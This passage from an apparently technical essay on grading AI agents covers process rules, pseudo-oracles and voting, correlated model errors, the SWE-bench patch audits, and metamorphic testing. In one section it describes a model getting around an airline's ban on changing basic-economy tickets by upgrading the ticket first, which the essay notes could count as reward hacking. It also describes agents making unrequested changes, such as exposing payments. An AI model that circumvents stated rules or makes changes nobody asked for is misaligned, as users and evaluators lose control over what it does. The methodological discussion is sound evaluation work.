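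These percentages probably don't carry over to other agent tasks. Che and colleagues grade how the agent's program behaves, not how the agent behaved while writing it, and they chose game mechanics partly because these have rules about legal orderings and conserved quantities. They also made their final-state grader by removing checks from one written to check every tick. Someone designing a grader for the final state alone might have added a counter of wall contacts to the game, so that the final state would record them.

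### EnvOS and the stale clinic address

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, test agents in software whose records change while they work. In one task, an agent books a clinic appointment, and the location of the session changes after the booking portal has shown it. A correct run has to meet five requirements:

- The booking is correct.
- The agent commits exactly once, where a commit is the action with real consequences, such as confirming the booking.
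- Nothing else has changed because of the agent.
- The agent completes the required steps that follow the booking.
- Its final report agrees with the booking it made.

The requirement to commit only once is a rule about the course of the run. An agent that books the wrong session, cancels it and then books the right one could end with a correct appointment, but it would break this rule by committing twice. The ban on other changes is a frame condition.

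Kadu and colleagues deliberately left out one plausible rule, that the agent must reopen the session page before it books. They recorded whether it did, but didn't count this toward success. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on none of 16 tasks when the confirmation screen showed nothing extra, on 2 with a reminder to check and a link to the original record, and on 15 with the current location on the screen. An agent that can see the current location doesn't need to reopen the session page, so with this rule, correct bookings could have been marked as failures. Reopening the page also doesn't guarantee that the agent books correctly.

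### The dispute over grading the path

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order. It calls such tests overly brittle because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test designers didn't expect. It recommends usually grading what the agent produced instead of the path it took. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against a rigid tool sequence for complex tasks.

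Anthropic's best-known example of an unexpected approach comes from τ²-bench. A distressed customer with a basic-economy ticket wanted to move a flight by two days, but the airline didn't allow flight changes on those tickets. The benchmark's expected response was a refusal. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model found that the policy allowed a change of cabin, so it upgraded the ticket first and then moved the flights, which the policy permits for other cabins. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

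This is a good example of a grader rejecting a route that its author hadn't foreseen, but it's weak evidence against process rules in particular. τ²-bench relies heavily on comparing final databases, so the run probably failed because the outcome check didn't allow for the changed reservation, not because the agent took the wrong steps.

Cao and colleagues found a similar case in which the outcome check was stricter than the written rules. A simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a reservation that the policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent refused, then found a new flight for $186. The customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never booked the flight, and the run passed. If the agent had booked it, the run would have failed because the target database allowed no changes. The task's two written assertions only prohibited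 cancelling or changing the original reservation, so a new booking would have satisfied them.

A narrow prohibition can therefore allow more unforeseen solutions than a complete target state. Requiring a step is riskier, because it rules out every solution that omits the step. But prohibitions can also be too broad. A rule such as "The agent sends no text messages" would fail an agent that texted Ben to ask whether he had paid in cash.

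Both companies' advice still allows graders to check the path. Anthropic's example grader for a refund requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to $100 or less and send a confirmation. Skipping the identity check would be wrong even if the caller turned out to be the right person. Google suggests having a language model judge whether the agent's steps solved the problem "successfully and safely".

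The flight example also shows that a process rule can depend on what its author meant. Anthropic calls the upgrade route legitimate in one article and a loophole in the other. It also notes that such clever paths could count as reward hacking, or gaming the rules, in other contexts. If the airline meant its ban to cover any ticket originally sold as basic economy, the agent got around it. The quoted policy doesn't make this clear, so a benchmark author who wants to fail the run should change the policy first.

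### When a process rule belongs to the task

The procedure for deciding whether a postcondition is required also works for process rules. The agent must have been able to discover the rule, as Che and colleagues also require, and the author should narrow any rule that a reasonable run could break harmlessly. Process rules need two further steps:

1. Imagine two runs that leave the same final state, only one of which breaks the rule. If the user or anyone else affected watched a recording of that run, would they have a reason to object? If not, the rule only describes the route that the author had in mind.
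2. Write the rule about the event that matters, not about a tool. "The agent verifies the caller's identity" allows for methods that "the agent calls `verify_identity`" doesn't.

For the dinner task, this gives the following results:

| Proposed rule | Would anyone object if the agent broke it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves the list before any request goes out | Yes, the user asked for this | Keep |
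| Payments never become public, even briefly | Yes, other people could see them | Keep |
| The agent opens the payment history before sending | Not if text messages show who has paid | Require evidence of each debt, from any source |
| The agent sends no text messages | Not if it only asks Ben whether he paid in cash | Forbid telling outsiders about the debts |
| The run takes at most ten turns | Only if time or cost matters to the user | Measure separately, or state the limit in the task |

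Requiring evidence of each debt also catches an agent that bills the right three people by guessing. The final state is correct and nobody has overpaid, but a user who saw the recording wouldn't want to rely on that agent again.

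## Comparing independent solutions with one another

The checks described so far all require the grader's author to know something about the right result in advance, and for some tasks nobody does. Suppose a user asks an agent how much a company overpaid its suppliers last year, and the evidence is spread across 4,000 invoices and contracts. Working out the total by hand would take weeks. An evaluator could instead give the same task to a second agent and compare the two totals.

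### Pseudo-oracles and voting

Davis and Weyuker proposed this idea for software in 1981. Their *pseudo-oracle* is a second version of a program that somebody has produced independently, for example a different team or a programmer using another language. Barr and colleagues write the check as a comparison of two versions on the same input *x*, which passes if

*f*₁(*x*) = *f*₂(*x*)

With *k* versions, the evaluator can count votes. Let *m*(*o*) be the number of versions that produce the output *o*. The oracle accepts if the most common output has at least *t* votes:

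max *m*(*o*) ≥ *t*

Setting *t* = *k* requires all versions to agree. For a majority, Barr and colleagues set *t* = ⌈*k*/2⌉, which means two votes out of three. When *k* is even, this formula requires only half the votes, so with two versions it would accept any pair of outputs. A strict majority needs ⌊*k*/2⌋ + 1 votes. To grade a run, the evaluator also has to check that the run's outcome won the vote.

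Engineers have used the same vote in running systems, where it is called *N-version programming*. Several versions of a program run in parallel, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. With only two versions, a disagreement shows that something is wrong, but there is no majority to decide which output to use. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. A grader with two solutions that disagree could similarly return no verdict and refer the run to a person.

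### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Agreement is good evidence only if the versions are unlikely to make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of that assumption. Students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

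The 27 resulting programs then ran on one million random tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a trusted 28th program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together. About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and the shared faults they examined all appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. One explanation Knight and Leveson suggest is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different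 people get the same parts wrong.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the original, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers and got much the same result. Of the 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language tried, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with an expected 115.

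Most of the shared failures came from the specification's requirement to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Several agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages.

Majority voting did reduce failures, cutting the average from 387 to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. However, more than half of the failures by individual programs came from one very bad program, and the other 47 averaged only about 173. A vote easily corrects for one bad program but not for a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 tests.

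### How often language models make the same mistake

The launch program is only one task, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in five languages. In 65.9% of program pairs, both programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if failures were independent. When one model wrote all five programs, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

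Asking a model for an unconventional solution or for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to how often programs failed together. An evaluator who wants a second solution should therefore get it from a different model rather than re-prompt the same one.

A pseudo-oracle misses an error only when the solutions it compares give the same wrong answer, which is a narrower condition than failing the same test. Multiple-choice exams provide a direct measure of how often this happens. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

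In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong out of more than 12,000. On one of these questions, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, though there were nine to choose from. Exams probably overstate how often agents would make the same mistake, because an exam question offers only a few wrong answers, while an agent can get a booking wrong in hundreds of ways.

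It isn't clear that better models will make more independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. These results are compatible because two models may rarely fail on the same question and still choose the same wrong answer when they do.

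### Why correct runs disagree

These studies use tasks where each question or test has one right answer. Nogueira and colleagues removed six problems that allowed several valid outputs, because correctness was hard to assess. Even with a single right answer, correct programs can disagree because of rounding. Knight and Leveson prevented this by giving every programmer the same function for comparing numbers. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) later showed that when programs make decisions by comparing rounded numbers, nothing can guarantee they will be consistent.

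For agents the problem is much larger. Suppose a task has several valid outcomes, and a correct run ends in outcome *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. Two independent correct runs both end in outcome *i* with probability *p*ᵢ², so the probability that they agree is

*S* = Σ *p*ᵢ²

Suppose four Friday flights to Boston tie for the lowest price, and correct agents choose among them at random. The probability that two correct runs choose the same flight is *S* = 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, so they disagree 75% of the time. If a trip has 60 equally likely valid combinations of flight, hotel and restaurant, two correct runs disagree more than 98% of the time.

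Now suppose that each agent books correctly with probability 0.8 and that wrong runs never agree with each other. Two runs can turn out as follows:

| Result | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct, same flight | 0.8² × 0.25 | 16% |
| Both correct, different flights | 0.8² × 0.75 | 48% |
| At least one wrong | 1 − 0.8² | 36% |

The runs disagree 84% of the time, and 0.48 / 0.84 = 57% of those disagreements are between two correct runs. In general, if each run is correct with probability *q*, this share is

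*q*²(1 − *S*) / (1 − *q*²*S*)

The share of disagreements that are between two correct runs rises as agents improve, and is 87% at *q* = 0.95. When there is only one valid outcome, *S* = 1 and the share is zero, so every disagreement involves a mistake.

More runs don't solve this. If five agents each book one of the four correct flights at random, there is a 59% chance that no flight gets three votes. A shared mistake can also win the vote. Suppose three quarters of agents book correctly, spread evenly over the four flights, and the rest all choose the same wrong one. Each correct flight then gets about 19% of the votes, and the wrong flight gets 25%.

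In practice, agents probably choose some correct solutions more often than others. If 85% of correct runs pick the first flight on the list and 5% pick each of the other three, two correct runs agree 73% of the time. The vote then works better on average, but it will usually reject a correct run that didn't pick the first flight.

### Comparing what every correct run must share

The remedy is to compare only properties that are the same in every valid solution. The evaluator chooses a function *h* that extracts these properties from an outcome, such that

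*h*(*a*) = *h*(*b*) for any two correct outcomes *a* and *b*.

For the Boston flights, *h* could return the fare, date, destination and number of bookings, but not the flight number. Two correct runs would then always match. If wrong runs still never match each other, the share of pairs that disagree falls from 84% to 36%, and every disagreement involves at least one wrong run. The function serves the same purpose as normalisation in a comparison with a trusted reference, except that here neither run is known to be correct.

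Comparing solutions is most useful for values that the author can't state in advance. The grader can check directly that the flight goes to Boston, because the user asked for that. The lowest fare may be unknown, but two agents that found it in the same set of flights must have paid the same amount. Likewise, two agents may describe and order the company's overpayments differently, but their totals should match.

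Some tasks have no specific value that every correct run should produce. If a user asks for a good restaurant that costs less than $50 a person, correct runs may choose different restaurants at different prices. They share only the fact that the price is below $50, and the grader can check that without a second run.

An evaluator can also choose a property that correct solutions don't all share. If the user asked for the cheapest flight but only a "comfortable" hotel, correct runs can differ in hotel price, so comparing the total cost of the trip would reject some of them. Comparing only fares avoids this, but it would accept two agents who booked $120 flights, one to Boston and one to Denver. A narrower comparison misses mistakes in whatever it leaves out, so those details need their own checks.

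### Accepted patches that behave differently

If two solutions differ in a way that might matter, they deserve a closer look. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, used such differences to look for mistakes that SWE-bench Verified's tests had missed. They started with 877 patches, or code changes, that three coding tools had written and the benchmark had accepted. For each patch, they used their PatchDiff technique to prompt a language model to write a test that passes with the tool's patch and fails with the developers' own fix, or the reverse. They ran each test that achieved this 20 times on both versions to remove tests with unstable results.

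PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the accepted patches. Wang and colleagues then inspected 77 of these by hand:

| Judgement | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to tell | 51 | 66.2% |

Based on this sample, an estimated 11.0% of all accepted patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' scores by about six percentage points. Half of the 22 wrong patches in the sample would have passed even if the benchmark had run every test in the project.

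The 51 undecided cases are another form of the problem of multiple valid outcomes. In one, a plotting library crashed when saving a figure. The tool's patch fixed the crash but left one part of the figure empty after reloading, while the developers' fix kept that part available. The issue didn't specify which behaviour was right. A grader that failed every patch whose behaviour differed from the developers' fix would have rejected at least four correct patches in the sample, and possibly as many as 55.

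The study also shows that comparing a tool's patch with a human solution can expose additional changes. Of the 77 patches, 21 differed because the tool had changed something the developers had not, and only four because the tool had left out a change. The additional changes accounted for eight of the 22 wrong patches. For example, one tool fixed the reported bug in Django but also repeated a line of code, which put duplicate entries in a list.

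### Checking a reference with a panel of programs

Wang and colleagues could treat the developers' fix as a fairly good guide, but a single reference can be misleading. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) examines tests that language models wrote for programming-contest problems. Each test needs an input and an expected output, and a common shortcut is to take the expected output from one program that the contest has accepted. Liang and colleagues checked this shortcut by running the same inputs on other accepted programs and removing any test on which the programs disagreed.

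This changed the result of an experiment on better ways to write tests. One method slightly altered the inputs of existing tests. When a single program supplied the answers, the method seemed to improve the detection of faulty programs by 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points. Removing the questionable tests reduced the improvement to between −1.5 and 2.2 points. Relying on a single program had therefore inflated the gain by 9.46 to 14.85 points, and adding a second accepted program to the check removed most of that inflation.

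Most of the disagreements came from inputs that broke the contest problem's rules, where even a correct program may do anything. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the rejected inputs without seeing what the programs had done. From their judgements, Liang and colleagues estimate that both reviewers would call 94.41% of all rejected inputs invalid and 3.60% valid. So when accepted programs disagree, the input is usually, but not always, invalid. Similarly, when several strong agents disagree about a task, the evaluator should check whether the request is ambiguous before deciding that some failed.

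Liang and colleagues also tested whether the models themselves could predict the expected outputs. On inputs where three accepted programs agreed, one model's predictions matched the programs' outputs 27.79% of the time and another's matched 50.12%. Both models were small, and a current frontier model would probably do better. Still, an evaluator who needs a second solution should have a model write a program and run it, instead of asking the model what the program would return.

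All the contest problems in this study had one exact correct output, so its panel never had to deal with several valid answers.

### When separate solutions agree against the grader

Agreement between solutions can also show that the reference itself is wrong, as happened in the September 2026 software revival study *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*. During the audit that found the study's 28 grader defects, three investigations began because solutions that the grader had failed agreed with one another.

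In one case, three models calculated foreign-currency amounts that matched each other to the last bit but differed from the reference, which used a scale factor that the specification never defined. In another, three models produced logs that matched byte for byte but recorded an event one step earlier than the reference did. The reference contradicted the specification's worked example. The usual calibration had missed the error because the reference program had also generated the expected answers, so the test compared the program with itself.

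Three models are very unlikely to produce the same long number by chance, but they could agree either because they all read the specification correctly or because they share a mistake. In another case, four solutions agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The code that generated the task had repaired a polygon with crossing edges before measuring its area, but the grading code had not, so the two used different definitions of area. The paper recommends checking for such mismatches before changing the reference.

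Three investigations are too few to show how often this kind of agreement comes from a bad reference and how often from a shared mistake. But the check takes almost no extra work, because the evaluator already has the failed runs and only has to see whether they failed in the same way.

### Extras that several solutions share

Comparing solutions reveals an unrequested change only if some of them make it and others don't. Suppose two agents do the dinner task, and the evaluator compares everything they changed except the wording of the descriptions. If only one agent makes the user's payments public, the comparison shows the difference. If both do, the final states match, which looks like evidence that both runs are correct.

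Let *e* be the probability that a run includes a particular extra, and assume that runs vary independently.

| How common the extra is | Both runs have it | Only one has it | Neither has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.1 | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| *e* = 0.9 | 81% | 18% | 1% |

The two solutions differ in 18% of pairs, whether the extra change to the privacy setting is rare or common. When it is common, both solutions are wrong in nearly all the pairs that match. A vote among three runs would then favour the change 97% of the time, so a careful agent that left the setting alone would usually be outvoted.

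Models may share such a habit because they learned from similar data, but the environment can also cause the same extra in many runs. In Li's experiment, for example, most models left a duplicate about 74% of the time when the network delivered requests twice. At that rate, two independent runs would both contain a duplicate 55% of the time and both be free of duplicates only 7% of the time.

PatchDiff could detect additional changes because it compared the tools' patches with work by human developers. If two tools had both added the same unnecessary change, comparing their patches with each other would not have revealed it. A human solution is only a partial safeguard, since people can have the same habits. A frame condition avoids the problem because it doesn't compare runs. It rejects a changed privacy setting whether one agent in ten makes the change or all of them do.

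## Comparing the same agent on related tasks

Comparing two agents helps only if they make different mistakes. An evaluator can instead give one agent two related tasks whose correct results must either match or differ in a known way. For example, if the user rewords a request to collect the dinner money, the agent should still send the same payment requests to the same people. The evaluator can check this without knowing who owes what.

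### Metamorphic relations

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed this technique as a way to derive new tests from ones a program had already passed. In one example, a program looks up the position of a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly finds 25 in position 6. The tester then searches for the neighbours of 25, which are 18 in position 5 and 40 in position 7. Both searches fail because the program starts in the middle of the list and skips one number too many when it moves right. This error did not affect the search for 25.

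Anyone can check the position of 25, but the technique also works where checking is impractical. For example, it is hard to confirm that a route through a large road network is the shortest possible. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest route between two towns must be the same length in both directions.

A *metamorphic relation* is a property that must hold between the results of two or more related inputs. For two inputs, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

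*R*ᵢ(*x*, *x*′) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′))

Here *f* is the program, *x* is the source input and *x*′ is the follow-up input that the tester derives from it. If the inputs satisfy *R*ᵢ, the outputs must satisfy *R*ₒ. For the road network, *R*ᵢ holds when *x*′ is *x* with the two towns swapped, and *R*ₒ holds when the two lengths are equal. Every correct program satisfies this implication, so the implication is a partial oracle in Weyuker's sense.

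### Relations between final states

Two correct runs of an agent may differ in their messages and tool calls, so a relation for agents should compare what the runs changed. Let Δ be the collection of changes in the source run and Δ′ the collection in the altered run, leaving out record numbers, times and the wording of descriptions. Each run starts from its own fresh copy of the environment. The dinner task then allows relations like these:

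| Alteration | Source task | Altered task | Required relation | Extra it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the request | "Request the money for Friday's dinner from everyone who hasn't paid me back." | "Some people still owe me for Friday's dinner. Send them payment requests." | Δ′ = Δ | One that depends on the wording |
| Add an unrelated contact | The contacts are the coworkers and their manager | The contacts also include a plumber | Δ′ = Δ | A message to every contact |
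| Reorder the records | The note lists Ana first | The note lists Chloe first | Δ′ = Δ | A second request to whoever comes first |
| Add a debtor | Four coworkers came | Eve came too, and her recorded share is $30 | Δ′ = Δ plus one $30 request to Eve | A second request to every debtor |
| Remove an unneeded permission | The agent can change privacy settings | The agent cannot change them | Δ′ = Δ | A changed privacy setting |

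A relation exposes an extra action only if the alteration affects that action. Suppose the agent makes the user's payments public in every run. The change appears on both sides of the first four comparisons, so all four relations hold. Only removing the permission produces a mismatch. An agent that sends every request twice also satisfies most of the relations, but adding Eve exposes the duplication because the number of requests rises from six to eight instead of seven.

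None of the five would expose an agent that always texts the coworkers' manager and nobody else. To expose it, the evaluator would have to remove the agent's permission to send texts but still let it read them, since it may need them to find out who paid. An evaluator who already suspects a particular extra action can usually catch it with less work by using a frame condition, which needs only one run.

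Relations are more useful when nobody knows the right result. If the task is to find overpayments in 4,000 invoices, the evaluator could add a record showing that the company paid a $500 invoice twice. The agent's total should rise by exactly $500, whatever it was before.

Requiring Δ′ = Δ is too strict when a task has several correct outcomes, as with the tied flights to Boston. The evaluator should again compare only what every correct run must share.

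### How many relations approach a full oracle

In small conventional programs, a few relations can do nearly as well as a full oracle. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (2014), Liu, Kuo and colleagues gave computer science students three hours of training, then asked them to write relations for five Java programs. The trainers discarded 11 invalid relations, leaving 99. Liu and colleagues tested these on 4,733 copies of the programs, each with one small deliberate fault.

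They measured success on a scale between two benchmarks. A score of 0 means that the relations detected only as many faults as random tests that notice nothing but crashes. A score of 1 means that they did as well as random tests that compare every output with that of the correct program. With *n* for the number of faults detected, the score is

(*n*₍relations₎ − *n*₍crashes₎) / (*n*₍oracle₎ − *n*₍crashes₎)

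Reaching 0.9 took an average of three to six randomly chosen relations, depending on the program. Nineteen of the 99 relations reached 0.9 on their own. All the relations for a program together scored between 0.96 and 1.18. Scores above 1 are possible because the relations generate different tests. The relations also exposed three faults that nobody had planted.

The choice of relations mattered as well as the number. Four assessors grouped the relations by similarity, and relations from different groups generally detected more faults than the same number chosen at random. Six rephrasings of the dinner request would therefore probably reveal fewer faults than a mixture of the alterations in the table.

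In *Automating Unit and Integration Testing with Partial Oracles* (2011), Just and Schweiggert tested part of an image encoder with five relations. Under one relation, flipping the input image along its diagonal should flip the encoder's output in the same way. They seeded 1,977 ordinary faults, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and 206 faults in the program's object-oriented structure, of the sort a programmer might introduce when joining components.

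| Relations | Ordinary faults detected | Structural faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Each one alone | 81% to 91% | 41% to 73% |
| All five | 96% | 97% |

These figures somewhat overstate how useful the relations are, because about 40% of the ordinary faults and 20% of the structural ones crashed the program, and a tester would have noticed those anyway. Among the faults that didn't cause a crash, a single relation detected very roughly 70% to 85% of the ordinary ones and a quarter to two thirds of the structural ones. The flipped image was the best test for ordinary faults but detected only 58% of the structural faults, including crashes.

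Just and Schweiggert also built one relation that combined the flip with the addition of a second random image. It detected 96% of one kind of fault and 97% of the other, about the same as all five original relations, and needed only three runs of the encoder per test. An agent evaluator could similarly rephrase the request, shuffle the records and add Eve in a single altered task. This would save runs, but a violation would be harder to trace to its cause.

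### False alarms with language models

Both studies used deterministic programs and exact relations. Cho and colleagues tried the method on language models, where neither condition holds. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them for four tasks, including question answering and judging the sentiment of a text. They then ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and a smaller open model, all of which are now old. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests, and the rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

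The researchers examined more than 900 of the reported violations by hand and judged only 62% to be real faults. The rest were false alarms, most often because the alteration had changed the meaning of the input, as when a misspelling turned "the capital of Chile" into "the apitpul of Chile". In other cases the two answers differed but were both acceptable. For example, a model could correctly answer either "son" or "successor" when asked how Charles II was related to Charles I.

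The datasets came with labelled answers, so Cho and colleagues could also see what the relations missed:

| | Source answer matches the label | Source answer differs from the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Relation holds** | 53% | 27% |
| **Relation violated** | 11% | 10% |

The source answer differed from the label in about 37% of tests, and in nearly three quarters of those the relation held anyway. Some of these source answers were acceptable alternatives to the label, but a wrong answer to the source question often comes with the same wrong answer to the altered one. In the 11% of tests in the lower left cell, checking the source answer would have found no error, and the fault was probably in the answer to the altered question.

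Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that the method is worth using despite the false alarms, because one relation can check millions of generated tests without labels. Terragni lists relations for agents among the open problems.

### Two attempts at relations for agents

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applied the idea to agents that schedule meetings, book travel, handle support tickets and take shop orders. Alterations to the requests included synonyms, reordered constraints, different date formats, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. An altered request should lead to an equivalent end state, even if the agent takes different actions. Agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 96.9% of runs with the original requests and 88.1% with the most heavily altered ones. With GPT-4o, the pass rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

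Gemini's percentages correspond to 155 and 141 passes out of 160 runs. All the runs came from the same 20 tasks, so a few tasks that are sensitive to wording could account for much of the drop. Some of the altered requests may also have changed meaning, as often happened in the study by Cho and colleagues.

*ReliabilityBench* doesn't remove the need for a grader. Its usual relation is

*v*(*S*, *S*₀) = *v*(*S*′, *S*₀)

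where *S*₀ is the starting state, *S* and *S*′ are the final states of the two runs, and *v* is a check that someone wrote for that task. If *v* ignores the user's privacy setting, the comparison ignores it too. Taken literally, the equation also holds when both runs fail. Gupta's results are therefore better evidence that wording affects agents than that relations can stand in for an oracle.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for checking whether a new version of an agent has become worse, sorts relations for agents into four families. The table gives a possible use of each family in the dinner task.

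| Family | An example from AgentAssay | Use in the dinner task |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reordering the agent's documents or tools leaves the result the same | Shuffle the notes |
| Perturbation | A little noise in the input leaves the verdict the same | Add a remark about the weather to the request |
| Composition | Swapping one agent in a pipeline for an equivalent one leaves the verdict the same | Let another agent find the debtors before this one bills them |
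| Oracle | Doing certain tasks twice has the same effect as doing them once | Repeat the request and expect no new payment requests |

The oracle family also includes checks that the output has the right format or respects a stated limit. These checks need only one run, so they are really postconditions. The example of doing a task twice suits jobs like tidying a data file, but it is doubtful for the dinner task, because a user who asks a second time may want reminders sent.

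Bhardwaj's experiments include 750 runs for analyzing metamorphic relations, across five models and three kinds of task. However, the paper reports no violation rates for the four families and leaves experiments with deliberately worsened agents for a later version. For now, the families are a helpful list of ideas, without evidence of how many faults they would find.

### Comparing rates over repeated runs

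Agents vary from run to run, so a single violation may not be caused by the alteration. Cho and colleagues took 99,099 tests that had failed once and reran them until each had run ten times. Only 28% failed all ten times, and 38% failed five times or fewer.

The evaluator can deal with this by comparing rates. Suppose nobody has told the evaluator whether Ana has paid. She either owes $30 or doesn't, so rephrasing the request should not affect how often the agent bills her. The evaluator wants to be able to detect a fall from 90% of runs to 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real fall. The number of runs needed with each wording is approximately

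*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 215

The values 1.645 and 1.282 are the normal distribution's cutoffs for the 5% and 10% risks. Testing for a change in either direction would take 263 runs with each wording.

Suppose the agent bills Ana in 194 of 215 runs with the original wording and in 172 of 215 with the new one, a fall of 10.2 percentage points. If the wording had no effect, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 points, so the fall is 3.0 standard errors, well above the threshold of 1.645. With only 20 runs per wording, results of 18 and 16 would show almost the same fall, but one at least that large would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

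The comparison shows that the wording matters, but not whether the new wording is better or worse. If Ana owes the money, the agent's error rate on her request rose from 10% to 20%. If she has already paid, it fell from 90% to 80%. Billing her in 194 of 215 runs was already a bad sign, because a reliable agent would bill her either every time or never. This reasoning doesn't apply when more than one choice is correct. An agent may book the first of two $120 flights in 80% of runs with one wording and 30% with another, and be right every time.

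Bhardwaj gives a smaller figure of about 100 runs for detecting a 10-point drop with the same two risks. This is about right if the evaluator knows the original rate is exactly 90%, because then only the new rate is uncertain. Bhardwaj also tried ending each test as soon as the evidence was clear, which cut the average from 100 runs to 22. But the agents' pass rate stayed at 100% throughout those experiments, so they show only how quickly such a test can end when nothing has gone wrong.

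Testing many relations at once raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent relations and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Bhardwaj's procedure for deciding whether to release a new version corrects for the number of tests.

Comparing two versions of an agent on the same pairs of tasks also makes imperfect relations more usable. If a relation doesn't hold for 5% of the pairs, both versions will tend to violate it on those pairs, and a violation rate above 5% in the new version still suggests that it is worse. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations made for the system and tracking their violation rates over time.

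### Consistent mistakes and doubtful relations

The main weakness of relations is that a consistently wrong program can satisfy them. Just and Schweiggert illustrate this with the rule sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*), which a program that always returned twice the correct sine would satisfy for every *x*. Likewise, an agent that always leaves out Chloe satisfies all five relations for the dinner task, including the one that adds Eve. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a review of 93 studies, describes the same weakness in methods that look for invented facts by rephrasing a question. These methods miss a false claim if the model repeats it in response to every version.

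A different relation can sometimes expose a consistent mistake. If the evaluator changes the records so that Chloe has already paid, the altered run should contain one fewer request than the source run. An agent that never bills Chloe would send the same two requests both times and violate the relation. The evaluator would have to repeat this test for each coworker, and must at least suspect that the agent might overlook someone.

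The opposite danger is a relation that a correct agent can violate. The relation that adds Eve assumes that each diner's share is recorded as $30. If the note instead says that the five diners split a $150 bill equally, adding Eve lowers each share to $25, and an agent that bills everyone correctly will violate the relation. Repeating the runs doesn't help identify such false alarms. In Cho and colleagues' reruns, 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad alteration appeared in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. It is better to have someone read the relations first. Liu and colleagues' trainers could usually spot an invalid one in less than a minute, though they had precise specifications.

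A violation also doesn't identify which run went wrong, so relations are a poor source of rewards for single runs. Suppose each run of the dinner task is correct 90% of the time, independently of the others, and two wrong runs never match. Out of 100 pairs of runs with different wordings, about 19 will violate the relation. In 18 of these, one run is correct, and in the remaining pair both are wrong. Penalising both runs in every such pair would punish 18 correct runs along with 20 wrong ones. The 19% violation rate is still usable as a measurement of the agent, because it shows that the agent is unreliable without anyone having to decide which runs failed.

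Another drawback of rewarding agreement is that an agent that never does anything satisfies every relation in the table for the dinner example except the one that adds a debtor.

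## Human and model judges

Anyone who reads the payment request that tells Ben, "You and Ana are the only ones who never pay," can tell that the user wouldn't have sent it. A script would struggle to reject it, because the script's author would need to list every insulting or indiscreet sentence. Comparing the descriptions that two agents write wouldn't help much either, since harmless descriptions also differ from each other.

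### People as the last resort

A human oracle is a person who decides whether behaviour is correct. People know many norms that no task description contains, such as not telling one friend about another's debts. They can also object to something nobody asked them to check.

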